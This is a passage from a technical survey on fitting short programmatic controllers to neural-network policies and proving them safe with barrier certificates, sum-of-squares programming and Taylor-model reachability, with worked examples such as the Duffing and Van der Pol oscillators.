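Zhu and colleagues put safety into the fitting itself. They score each state s on a simulated run of the program P, where π is the network:

score(s) = −(P(s) − π(s))² if s is safe

score(s) = −MAX if s is unsafe.

The first line is the squared distance between the two actions, negated because the search maximizes the score. In the second line, MAX is a large constant, so entering an unsafe state lowers the score far more than any ordinary disagreement does. The score of a run is the sum of these values over its states.

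Write θ for the list of numbers in the sketch, which all start at zero. Each round of the search draws a random direction δ from a normal distribution and tries two programs, one with numbers θ + νδ and one with θ − νδ, where ν is a small step. Simulated runs give the total scores D₊ and D₋. The update is

θ ← θ + α × (D₊ − D₋)/ν × δ,

where α, the learning rate, sets how far to move. If the first program scored higher, θ moves along δ, and if the second did, θ moves the opposite way. A larger difference produces a larger move.

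For example, let θ = (−10, −5), δ = (1, −0.5), ν = 0.1 and α = 0.001. The two trial programs have the numbers (−9.9, −5.05) and (−10.1, −4.95). If they score −40 and −36, the factor in front of δ is 0.001 × (−4)/0.1 = −0.04. θ then becomes (−10.04, −4.98), a small step towards the better program. The search repeats this until θ stops changing much.

The method only needs to run the program and query the network, so neither has to be differentiable. Like DAgger, it collects states from the program's own runs and compares the program's action in each state with the network's. Synthesis took between 41 seconds and about 20 minutes per benchmark on a desktop computer. The penalty applies only to states reached in simulated runs, so it makes a safe program more likely, but the verifier still has to prove that the program is safe.

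### Searching over a program language

So far, only the numbers in a fixed template have varied. Verma and colleagues' framework, *PIRL* (programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning), also searches over the program's structure. Its sketch is a grammar, which for the racing car allows any number of PID controllers joined by if-then conditions on the sensor readings, with all constants unspecified.

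The search starts with a pool of programs that imitate the network and keeps the one that earns the most reward. It then lists templates similar in structure to that program, shorter ones first, and sets their numbers with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of earlier trials to choose the next one. The template closest to the network becomes the new program. This program drives a lap, the network labels the states from that lap, and the search continues until the reward stops improving.

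Verma and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives average lap times in minutes and seconds.

| Version | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Full method | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| No branches | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| No network as guide | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |
| No states from the program's own laps | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |
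| No sketch | none in 12 hours | none in 12 hours |

Branches made almost no difference on the easier track and saved about six seconds on the harder one, so a single rule was nearly as good and would have been easier to verify. The search needed the sketch because the unrestricted language contains so many programs that it was unlikely to find a good one without it. The programs also finished on four tracks that were not used in training, while the network crashed on all four. Verma and colleagues proved only modest properties, such as limits on how abruptly the acceleration command can change, and did not prove that the car stays on the track.

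Later methods still fit the program by imitation but search for it differently. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) alternates between improving a mixture of network and program by gradient steps and projecting the result back to a pure program by imitation. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) combines a simple local search with dataset aggregation. Its short programs swung a pendulum up from rest almost as well as the network did.

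### Whether the network is needed as a guide

Training a safe program directly, without a network, can fail even when a suitable program exists. Zhu and colleagues tried it on the pendulum, with the action tightly limited to between −1 and 1. Despite many attempts at tuning, they could not train a linear rule that kept the rod up, either by policy gradients (a standard reinforcement learning method) or by random search on the reward. With the network as guide, they quickly found one. A likely reason, offered by Verma and colleagues, is that distance from the network is a simpler objective than reward, which adds up the consequences of many actions over a long run.

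This evidence covers particular search methods on one task, and other work suggests the opposite. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, Orfanos and Lelis (2023) argue that a guide is unnecessary for some program languages. They train a small ReLU network by ordinary reinforcement learning and then rewrite it as an if-then program with one linear rule for each on-off pattern of its neurons. The program can compute exactly the same function as the network, but the number of patterns limits the approach to small networks. The method produced short, effective programs on several control problems.

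*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that another direct method depends on carefully designed building blocks. *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution* (2024) describes earlier work that evolved simple equations into good controllers for cart-pole and for a car that has to climb a hill. It also criticises PIRL's templates because the user has to fix them in advance and may choose badly.

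The choice also depends on how the engineer will use the program. A program trained without the network may be safe, but there is no reason to expect its actions to be close to those of a large network trained separately. It could replace that network or act as its shield, but it would be a poor basis for an error bound.

### Controllers written by language models

Language models can now write the whole program, including its structure. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill. No neural controller is involved. The mill thins a hot slab over several passes, and before each pass the controller chooses the reduction in thickness, the waiting time and the rolling speed. In each round, the model proposes three strategies, picks one and writes the code. A simulator then runs the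 code on eight scenarios and returns a detailed breakdown of the results, which the model uses in the next round. The best program scored 55.5 on the eight scenarios, against 41.0 for a simple handwritten controller.

Siboni and colleagues verified the programs by translating their code into logical formulas for the SMT solver Z3. For all 174 programs in the pool, Z3 proved that the requested reduction never overshoots the target thickness, never exceeds the permitted limit and is never negative. Other requirements were harder to prove. For example, Z3 proved for 45 programs that rolling speed responds to force in a consistent direction and found counterexamples for two, and the researchers relied on randomised testing for the other 127. The translator could not handle array operations or helper functions, which is a drawback of allowing free-form code. An early version also kept outdated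 values for code it could not translate, which led to invalid proofs of one property for 63 programs.

The proofs cover the program's output in a single step, not the closed loop. The best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits in 13 of 81 test cases, compared with 4 for the handwritten controller, and none of the proved properties ruled this out. It also stalled in some unfamiliar conditions. In one case the slab was 5.400015 mm thick, the target was 2 mm and the largest permitted reduction was 3.4 mm. The remaining reduction of 3.400015 mm was just over the limit, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a reduction of about 0.5 mm. This satisfied every safety property, but the simulated mill ignores requests below 1 mm, so the same state recurred until the run ended.

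Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, takes the opposite route and puts the program inside a network. A language model decides on if-then rules and writes the weights that carry them out, with no training. If a state variable f takes only whole-number values, two ReLU neurons can test whether it is at least c:

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c).

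The test equals 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise, and one more neuron can combine several such tests. A model checker then computes the probability that the controller meets its requirement, and the language model revises the weights if the probability is too low. In 18 runs on three small environments, every first draft achieved the best possible probability.

A further experiment with a fuel-reserve requirement shows that closer imitation of optimal actions can make a controller violate its requirement. In one of six runs, the language model edited the weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the controller no longer met the requirement until a round of feedback from the model checker led to a correction. The technique does not directly apply to physical plants, because their states vary continuously. For example, at f = c − 0.5 the formula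 gives 0.5, so the test is neither true nor false.

### Pruning a large tree

A fitted tree is often larger than it needs to be. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, converted ten trained networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. The safest pruning operation merges two neighbouring leaves that return the same action. This doesn't change the tree's behaviour, so any existing safety proof remains valid.

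Their other methods do change the tree's behaviour. One limits its depth, and another removes splits where nearly all the training data agree on the action. The third, which did best in most environments, counts how often each node is used, removes the least used ones and reverses any cut that lowers the reward too much. It reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six with no loss of reward. In most environments the reward changed little over many cuts and then fell sharply. A smaller tree can also score higher. On a lunar landing task, a tree with 116 leaves scored 138 and one with 32 leaves scored 206, although scores varied so much between runs that part of this difference may be noise.

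Pruning the least-used branches can make a tree unsafe, because emergency manoeuvres are rare and the branches that handle them may be among those cut. Ringer and Tokic check the reward after each cut because some rarely used nodes turn out to be crucial, but a rare accident may not show up in a reward averaged over a limited number of runs. Any pruning that changes the tree's actions should therefore come before the safety proof, or the proof has to be redone.

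### How a poor sketch shows itself

When a sketch is too narrow, the first sign is usually that the program still disagrees with the network on states already in the data. More data will not help much in that case. If the program agrees with the network on those states but fails when it runs, the data probably lack the states that the program itself visits, and DAgger-style correction is the better remedy.

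If imitating a network takes a very large tree, a tree may be a poor fit for it. Bastani and colleagues needed 9,757 nodes to imitate a network that makes a simulated two-legged robot run. Their tree earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. Ringer and Tokic imitated a stronger network on the same kind of task with a tree limited to 1,024 leaves, which earned 5,023 compared with the network's 8,898. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree performs poorly when the expert is hard to approximate with a tree. Using linear leaves may be better than adding thousands more constant ones.

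Problems with the network or the sketch can also show up later, during verification. When a proof fails, Zhu and colleagues' tool shrinks the set of starting states around one chosen state and tries again. If the set keeps shrinking and no proof appears, they suspect that either the network is unsafe from that state or the sketch cannot express a safe program. Running the network from that state helps to show which. If the network also fails, it is a bad guide in that region. If it recovers easily, the engineer can first try a higher-degree certificate, in case only the proof was too weak, and then a richer program.

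A sketch can also restrict the program's form too little. The search then ends without a usable program, as it did when Verma and colleagues ran it without a sketch. The solution is to restrict the form further.

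## Proving the program safe for all time with a barrier certificate

A barrier certificate can prove that a fitted program stays safe from every starting state and at every later step. It requires a single function of the state that meets three conditions.

### Three conditions and why they suffice

Call the function E, and let s′ be the state that follows s when the program is in control. Zhu and colleagues require:

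1. E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
2. E(s) ≤ 0 for every starting state s.
3. E(s′) ≤ E(s) for every step from s to s′.

These conditions imply that every run s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on is safe. Condition 2 gives E(s₀) ≤ 0. By condition 3, E never increases from one state to the next, so E ≤ 0 at every later state, however long the run. Unsafe states have positive values by condition 1, so the run never reaches one. The states with E ≤ 0 therefore form an inductive invariant.

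Condition 3 is stricter than this argument requires. If a step raised E from −600 to −500, the run would still be on the safe side of the barrier, but E would fail the condition. Zhu and colleagues use the stricter version because it makes E much easier to search for.

Tools that treat time as continuous replace condition 3 with a condition on E's rate of change. *BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2025), for example, requires this rate to be negative wherever E = 0. Condition 3 does not cover what happens between control instants, while the continuous version assumes that the controller adjusts its action at every moment. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) uses the continuous version and adds a margin to keep the system safe between control instants.

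The conditions can also allow for disturbances. Zhu and colleagues add a bounded unknown term d to the plant's rate of change and require condition 3 to hold for every permitted value of d. In their lane-keeping benchmark, d represents the curvature of the road.

### Turning the conditions into sums of squares

To find E, Zhu and colleagues start with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown. With two state variables and a degree of at most 4, it has 15 terms:

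E(x, y) = c₀x⁴ + c₁x³y + c₂x²y² + … + c₁₄.

If the plant's equation and the program are both polynomials, the next state s′ is a polynomial in s, and so is E(s′). Each condition then requires a polynomial to be non-negative or strictly positive over a region.

To write a polynomial p as a sum of squares, the solver lists all terms of up to half the degree of p in a vector m and looks for a symmetric matrix W such that

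p = mᵀWm.

W must be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that mᵀWm is never negative, whatever numbers m contains. For p = x² − 2x + 2, m is (1, x), and the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1) works. Finding such a matrix is a *semidefinite program*, which is convex, so the solver cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

Conditions 1 and 2 apply only to part of the state space. For example, 2 − 2x is negative at x = 2 but not between −1 and 1, the region where 1 − x² ≥ 0. The following identity proves this:

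2 − 2x = (1 − x)² + 1 × (1 − x²).

Both terms on the right are non-negative throughout the region. The factor 1 in front of (1 − x²) is a *multiplier*. In general, a multiplier can be any sum of squares, and the solver chooses it. If the starting set is the box where x² ≤ 6.25 and y² ≤ 4, condition 2 becomes

−E = σ₀ + σ₁ × (6.25 − x²) + σ₂ × (4 − y²),

where σ₀, σ₁ and σ₂ are unknown sums of squares. An unsafe set that lies outside a box needs one such equation for each side of the box.

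The strict form of condition 3 keeps the search for E convex. Once the program is fixed, E(s) − E(s′) depends linearly on the coefficients of E. If two functions satisfy all three conditions, so does their average, and the solver can search for the coefficients and the multipliers in a single convex problem. Requiring only that E not rise where E = 0 would accept more certificates, but encoding this condition requires a multiplier on E itself. The problem is then no longer convex because it contains the product of two unknown polynomials. *Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to fix the multiplier in advance. This makes the problem convex again but may exclude every valid certificate.

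### The Duffing oscillator worked by hand

The Duffing oscillator from the previous section is a complete example that a reader can check with a calculator. Its position x changes at the rate y, and its velocity y changes at the rate −0.6y − x − x³ + a.

The starting set is the box with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2. A state is unsafe if x or y lies outside −5 to 5. The synthesised program has two rules, each with its own certificate. It uses a = 0.39x − 1.41y where E₁ ≤ 0, with

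E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680.

Elsewhere it uses a = 0.88x − 2.34y if E₂ ≤ 0, with

E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619.

If both values are positive, the program aborts.

The second rule exists because the first certificate does not cover the starting state (2.249, 2). At that state, the terms of degree 4, 3 and 2 in E₁ sum to 636.2, 654.5 and 518.6. Subtracting 680 from their total leaves about +1,129, so the state lies outside the first invariant. For E₂, the sums are 343.9, −83.0 and 193.9. Subtracting 619 from their total leaves about −164, so the state lies inside the second invariant. The same calculation shows that each of the four corners of the starting box lies in exactly one of the two invariants.

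| State (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ | Rule in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | +1,129 | −164 | second |
| (2.5, 2) | +1,678 | −6.6 | second |
| (2.5, −2) | +561 | −105 | second |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | +105 | first |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1.2 | +213 | first |

Two invariants that cover the corners of the box may still miss other states in it, so Zhu and colleagues use the SMT solver Z3 to check that every starting state lies in at least one of them.

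Condition 3 holds at the state (1, 1), for example. E₁ is −473.7 there and the first rule applies, so the action is 0.39 − 1.41 = −1.02. The position changes at a rate of 1 and the velocity at −0.6 − 1 − 1 − 1.02 = −3.62. After one step of 0.01 seconds, the state is (1.01, 0.9638) and E₁ is −477.6, a drop of about 3.9. This leaves some room for an action that differs slightly from the program's. The proof requires that E₁ not rise at any state, and the sum-of-squares solver establishes this for all states at once.

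These hand calculations illustrate the proof but can't replace it, because the published coefficients are rounded to one decimal place. At (−2.5, −2), rounding could change E₁ by about 9, much more than the margin of 1.2. The published E₁ also violates condition 1 far from the box. At the unsafe point (0, −40), it equals −17,160. A term of 0.02y⁴ would make it positive there, but would have been rounded to zero.

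### Adding branches until the proof covers every start

The user supplies only the linear sketch, and a counterexample-guided loop adds branches as proofs fail. It works as follows:

1. Find a starting state that no invariant covers yet. At first, this can be any starting state.
2. Take a region around that state, initially large enough to include the whole starting set.
3. Fit a program to the network, using runs that start in this region.
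4. Search for a certificate that proves the program safe from every starting state in the region.
5. If the search fails, halve the radius of the region and return to step 3.
6. If it succeeds, store the program as a new branch, with its invariant as the branch condition.
7. Stop if the invariants together cover the starting set. Otherwise return to step 1.

In the Duffing example, the loop first picked the state (−0.46, −0.36) and shrank the region around it until it could prove the first rule safe from that region. Z3 then found that (2.249, 2) was still uncovered, so the loop fitted the second rule around that state.

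Shrinking the region can help because the program then has to work for fewer starting states and the certificate has to include fewer states. An invariant often covers more than the region it was computed for, so a few branches may be enough even if each region is small.

Neither invariant alone contains the starting box, so the proof relies on their union also being an invariant. If the current state is in the first invariant, the program uses the first rule, and by condition 3 the next state is in the first invariant too. If the current state is only in the second invariant, the program uses the second rule, and the next state is in the second invariant. Either way, the next state is in the union, which contains no unsafe states, so the combined program is safe. The argument works for any number of branches.

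The branch conditions therefore have to be the invariants rather than the smaller regions from which the loop started. A run can leave one of those regions at the next step, and the program might then switch to another rule before the run reaches any useful state that the first proof guarantees.

If the loop ends, the program is safe, but the loop may never end. If no program that fits the sketch is safe from some starting state, the loop keeps halving the region around that state without finding a proof. It can also find a proof every time and still not finish. Similarly, the intervals from 0 to 1/2, 1/2 to 3/4, 3/4 to 7/8 and so on each cover half of the remaining distance to 1, but no finite number of them reaches it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the region can become arbitrarily small and that nothing limits the number of counterexamples. The loop did finish on all 15 of their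 benchmarks.

### What a higher degree buys

The engineer has to choose the degree of E before the search begins. A polynomial of degree d in n variables has (n + d)!/(n! d!) coefficients. This number grows slowly with d for two variables and very quickly for 16, and the matrix W grows in the same way.

| Degree | Coefficients, 2 variables | Rows of W, 2 variables | Coefficients, 16 variables | Rows of W, 16 variables |
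|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 153 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 4,845 | 153 |
| 6 | 28 | 10 | 74,613 | 969 |
| 8 | 45 | 15 | 735,471 | 4,845 |

Condition 3 evaluates E at the next state, so for the cubic Duffing loop a quartic E gives a polynomial of degree 12, and W has 28 rows. The continuous-time version multiplies the gradient of E, which has degree 3, by the closed loop, which also has degree 3. The resulting polynomial has degree 6, so W has only 10 rows.

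Zhu and colleagues varied the degree on three benchmarks, with a two-hour limit. An intervention is a step at which the program, running as a shield, overrides the network. Overhead is the running time the shield adds.

| Benchmark | Variables | Degree of E | Verification time | Interventions | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 | none in 2 hours | – | – |
| Pendulum | 2 | 4 | 22.6 s | 40,542 | 7.82% |
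| Pendulum | 2 | 8 | 23.6 s | 30,787 | 8.79% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 2 | none in 2 hours | – | – |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 24 s | 128,851 | 6.97% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 8 | 25.1 s | 123,671 | 26.85% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 2 | 172.9 s | 43,952 | 8.36% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 4 | 540.2 s | 37,990 | 9.19% |
| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 8 | none in 2 hours | – | – |

The failures at degree 2 and degree 8 probably have different causes. For the pendulum, a certificate of degree 2 allows only simple shapes such as an ellipse, and perhaps no ellipse can contain the required starting states, exclude the unsafe states and be invariant. A longer time limit might not have helped. For the platoon, a certificate of degree 8 has 735,471 coefficients, so the solver may have been too slow.

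Where a higher degree works, it tends to produce a larger invariant, which restricts the network less. The pendulum shield intervened about a quarter less often at degree 8 than at degree 4. However, the controller has to evaluate the polynomial at every step, so a higher degree also adds overhead. For the self-driving car, it nearly quadrupled the overhead and reduced interventions by only 4%. Degree 4, which Zhu and colleagues used in their main experiments, was the only one of the three degrees that worked on all three benchmarks.

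### Newer solvers

Later tools avoid the product of unknown polynomials by guessing E first. Zhao and colleagues train a small network made only of additions and multiplications, so its output is a polynomial. They train it on sampled states and penalise violations of the certificate conditions. With E known, finding the multipliers is a convex problem again, and the tool can break it into smaller problems. If the check fails, the tool looks for the state that most violates the conditions, samples more violations nearby and uses them to retrain the certificate, whereas counterexamples in Zhu and colleagues' loop lead to a new program.

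On 36 polynomial systems, this tool found certificates for 34. A solver for the non-convex problem found them for 16, and solvers with multipliers fixed in advance found them for 17, as did FOSSIL, which trains neural certificates and checks them with an SMT solver. The tool's running time still grew quickly with the number of variables, from 37 seconds for a system with 13 to 164 seconds for 17 and 33 minutes for 23. The certificates for these large systems were all of degree 2, so even the one with 23 variables had only 300 coefficients.

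Many plants are not polynomial to begin with. The equation of a pendulum, for example, contains the sine of its angle θ, which Zhu and colleagues replace with a Taylor approximation. Chaubey and colleagues avoid this error by *lifting*, which treats the sine and cosine as extra state variables. If s = sin θ, c = cos θ and ω is the angular velocity, then

rate of change of s = cω

rate of change of c = −sω.

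Both equations are polynomial, and the solver also receives the constraint s² + c² = 1. On models of a turning vehicle and a flying robot with several rotors, lifting gave larger certified regions with less computation than the finest piecewise polynomial approximation tested. Lifting adds variables and is harder to combine with a stepwise plant model, because after one forward Euler step of length t, s² + c² equals 1 + t²ω² and the constraint no longer holds exactly.

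### Certificates proposed by language models

Any method, including a language model, can be used to guess a barrier certificate, because the guess is checked separately. A bad guess wastes time but does not produce a false proof, provided that the check is exact.

*BarrierBench*, published in November 2025, was an early large test of this idea. It contains 100 systems with one to eight variables. A language model receives a description of the system, along with the solution to a similar problem if the database holds one, and proposes a formula for E. The tool tests the formula at 5,000 sampled states and discards it if any state violates a condition. Formulas that pass go to an SMT solver, which looks for a violation anywhere in the region. If the solver finds a violation, the model receives it and tries again, first adjusting the coefficients and later the form of the formula. With Claude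 Sonnet 4, the full method solved 90 systems, compared with 41 for a single prompt. With GPT-4o, it solved 46, compared with 17.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear that the method can verify a given program. In 68 of the 100 systems, the language model also chose the controller, and it could pick one that made the certificate simple. Some of the other problems are easy. In one two-variable system, every step divides the distance from the origin by 100, so a circle that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones is enough. The ten unsolved systems combine trigonometric and exponential terms, and the SMT solvers often ran out of time on such systems.

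When an SMT solver cannot settle a condition, *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) has a language model try to write a proof in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. In one example, the plant's equations contained a cosine and the state space was unbounded. The only suitable SMT solver stopped without an answer on the boundary condition after 30 seconds, but the model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded. The method solved eight of the ten systems that Taheri and colleagues had left open and 81 of the 105 problems in a new benchmark, which also includes stability problems.

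Lean helped only with non-polynomial systems. Of the 81 certificates, 41 were for polynomial systems, and SMT solvers alone verified all of these in an average of 1.65 seconds. They verified only 18 of the 40 certificates for non-polynomial systems. An engineer with a polynomial program and a polynomial plant therefore usually doesn't need Lean, at least on problems of this size.

A much smaller language model can also help find certificates. In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 100,000 systems paired with certificates, and used sum-of-squares programming to check the certificates it proposed. The table shows the share of 1,000 new systems that each method solved.

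| State variables | Language model | Non-convex solver | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |
| All | 61.0% | 36.4% | 58.7% |

The language model overtook FOSSIL at four variables and was also faster, averaging 1.8 seconds per system compared with FOSSIL's 14.3. But the test systems came from the same generator as the training data, which probably favours the language model. It may do worse on closed loops from real plants.

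### What a failed search shows

Ren and Zhao's test also shows that a failed search for a certificate is weak evidence that a system is unsafe. They built each system by choosing a certificate first and then deriving equations of motion that satisfy it, so every system was safe. Yet all three methods failed on more than a third of them.

The search for a certificate can fail even when the program is safe. The degree of E may be too low, as it probably was for the pendulum at degree 2. Raising the degree does not always help. Cao and colleagues cite a stable polynomial system in two variables that has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree (a Lyapunov function proves stability in much the same way as a barrier certificate proves safety). For step-by-step systems with randomness, however, *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid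 Verification* (2026) shows that if a continuous function strictly satisfies the paper's conditions, so does some polynomial. The search still has to fix a degree in advance, and that degree may be too low.

Even a valid E can fail the check, because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares. The best-known example is Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1. Multipliers can overcome this on a bounded region. Chaubey and colleagues cite a theorem by Putinar which guarantees, under mild conditions, that a polynomial that is strictly positive on such a region can be proved positive there using sum-of-squares multipliers. But the guarantee holds only if the multipliers can have any degree, and a solver has to limit their degree.

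SMT solvers may run out of time, and dReal sometimes reports only that a slightly weakened version of the query has a solution, which neither confirms nor refutes the original condition. Cao and colleagues therefore label a candidate "rejected" only if they find a state that violates a condition, and "unresolved" if they find neither a proof nor a violation. If every candidate fails, they report "search exhaustion". None of these labels means that the system is unsafe.

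If the solver finds that the convex problem has no solution, then, apart from numerical error, no certificate exists with the chosen degrees for E and the multipliers. The program may still be safe. Showing that it is unsafe requires finding a run that enters the unsafe set.

The Duffing oscillator is a good example of the difference. The loop added a second rule because it had not proved the first one safe from (2.249, 2). But under the first rule, the velocity changes at the rate −2.01y − 0.61x − x³, which describes a spring with friction. The energy of this spring is

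V = y²/2 + 0.305x² + x⁴/4.

In continuous time, its rate of change is

y × (−2.01y − 0.61x − x³) + (0.61x + x³) × y = −2.01y²,

so the energy never rises. To become unsafe, the oscillator would need an energy of at least 12.5 to reach a speed of 5, or about 164 to reach a position of 5. At (2.249, 2) its energy is only 9.9, so it can do neither. The function V − 12.5 is itself a barrier certificate of degree 4. (In the stepwise model, the energy can rise very slightly when the velocity is near zero, but a small added xy term can offset this.)

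The energy at the corners of the starting box is 13.7, slightly too high for this argument. But friction would remove at least 5 units while the speed rose from 2 to 5, so the oscillator can't become unsafe from there either. Zhu and colleagues write that neither rule is safe on its own for every starting state, but the first one is safe in continuous time. The loop needed the second rule only because the certificate it had found for the first was too small.

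## Computing every state the program can reach in a fixed time

A barrier certificate covers unlimited time, but someone has to find one, and an ordinary one does not show that the system ever reaches its goal. If the task has a fixed duration, a verifier can instead follow the whole starting set through the closed loop, one control period at a time. Tools that verify neural networks directly do the same. A short program makes the controller's output much easier to compute, because the verifier can evaluate a linear rule on a whole set of states with little or no error.

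### One control period

Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, present VEL, a tool that verifies short programs in this way and adjusts those that fail. Their running example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables:

rate of change of x = y

rate of change of y = (1 − x²)y − x + a.

The controller chooses an action a every 0.05 seconds for 120 steps, or six seconds in all. At the start, x is between −0.51 and −0.49, and y is between 0.49 and 0.51. The state has to finish in a small target square, where x and y are both between −0.05 and 0.05. On the way it must avoid an obstacle, the rectangle where x is between −0.3 and −0.25 and y is between 0.2 and 0.35. The program has two rules:

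if 28.33x + 4.23y + 4.16 ≥ 0, then a = 6.79x − 8.56y + 0.35

otherwise, a = 11.01x − 13.50y + 8.71.

The second rule steers the state past the obstacle, and the first then takes it to the target.

In each control period, the verifier encloses the current states, evaluates the program on that enclosure to find the possible actions, and integrates the plant's equations for 0.05 seconds with the action held constant. The result encloses the states at the start of the next period.

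The first enclosure is the starting square. The verifier can write it as x = −0.5 + 0.01p and y = 0.5 + 0.01q, where p and q each range from −1 to 1. The left side of the branch condition is between −8.2 and −7.6 throughout the square, so only the second rule applies. Substituting x and y into it gives

a = −3.545 + 0.1101p − 0.135q.

This formula is exact, and it records which action belongs to which state. Integrating the plant for 0.05 seconds then gives approximately

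x = −0.478 + 0.0101p + 0.0003q

y = 0.364 + 0.0053p + 0.0035q,

plus a small interval for the error. The range of y has narrowed slightly, from 0.02 to about 0.018. If the verifier had kept only the range of the action, from −3.79 to −3.30, it would have computed a range of about 0.046 for y.

Each of these formulas, with its error interval, is a Taylor model. Chen, Ábrahám and Sankaranarayanan (2012), in *Taylor Model Flowpipe Construction for Non-linear Hybrid Systems*, show how to compute one without knowing the exact solution of the plant's equation. In their example, a state x starts at some value x₀ between 0 and 0.5 and changes at the rate 1 + x². The verifier begins with the guess x = x₀, substitutes it into the equation and integrates over time, which gives x₀ + t + x₀²t. It substitutes this new guess in turn and keeps the terms up to degree four:

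x₀ + t + x₀²t + x₀t² + t³/3.

Another round leaves these terms unchanged, so they form the polynomial part. To find the interval, the verifier starts with a trial error range, such as −1 to 1, and repeats the calculation with that error included. For times up to 0.2, Chen and colleagues obtain a new range of −0.6 to 0.82. This lies inside the trial range, which proves that the trial range was wide enough, and further rounds can shrink it. The true error is much smaller. For x₀ = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the polynomial gives 0.6303 and the exact solution is 0.6320.

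The polynomial has time t as a variable, so it describes the state throughout the period. The verifier evaluates it over the whole period to check for contact with the obstacle, and at the end to obtain the next enclosure.

The error intervals make the enclosures grow. If z is between −1 and 1 and is known only to within 0.1, then z² is known only to within 0.21. Multiplication also raises the degree of the polynomial. To keep the degree manageable, the verifier has to drop some terms and widen the interval to cover them.

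### When an enclosure crosses a branch

The first period was easy because the whole square was on one side of the branch, but a later enclosure may lie on both sides. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* that trees are harder than networks in this respect. A tree may return completely different actions in similar states, whereas a network usually returns similar ones.

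One of Schilling and colleagues' examples is a three-leaf decision tree that controls a cart-pole. It pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and it pushes right otherwise. If an enclosure crosses one of these boundaries, the verifier can join the two cases and allow for any action between a full push left and a full push right. This leaves only one set to follow, but the set grows quickly. After one control period of 0.02 seconds, the range of possible cart velocities is almost 0.4 metres per second wider. Splitting the enclosure at the boundary keeps the sets smaller, but the verifier then has more of them to follow.

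Splitting can also lose precision. Cutting a curved Taylor model, unlike cutting a box parallel to its sides, does not generally produce two sets of the same kind. Schilling and colleagues therefore enclose the Taylor model in a box before cutting it, which discards the recorded links between the state variables. *VESPA* offers a choice between boxes and zonotopes. The tree can cut boxes exactly, but moving them through the plant loses precision. Zonotopes avoid that loss when the plant is linear, but they lose precision when the tree cuts them. The better choice depends on the task. *VESPA* uses boxes for cart-pole and zonotopes for mountain car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

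Chen and colleagues avoid cutting the Taylor model by narrowing the range of starting values and times that it covers. In one example, the two state variables are

x₁ = −5x₀ + x₀t and x₂ = x₀t − t²,

each with an error of up to 0.1, and the system switches to another rule where x₁ ≤ x₂. Substituting the formulas gives t² ≤ 5x₀ + 0.2. Since x₀ is at most 0.01, a switch can happen only up to t = 0.5, although the period lasts until 0.8. It also requires x₀ to be at least −0.04, although the full range of x₀ begins at −1. The verifier keeps the same polynomials and applies them over these smaller ranges, so the links between the variables survive. The narrowed set may still include some states that are not on the switching side.

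In a sample of boxes from *VESPA*'s cart-pole proofs, the median excess after one step was at most 0.02% of the box's width. Even an excess this small matters near a branch, because if a box extends slightly too far into a neighbouring leaf, the verifier has to follow an additional piece under a different action, and that piece may move to states that the real system never enters. *VESPA* reduces the number of boxes, without losing anything, by discarding any box that lies inside another with the same action. Kresse and colleagues also allow merging boxes that fall into the same region of the controller, which saves more memory but may enlarge the enclosure.

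VEL does not split at all, because it analyses a smoothed version of the program that blends the two rules near the boundary.

### A program that works but fails verification

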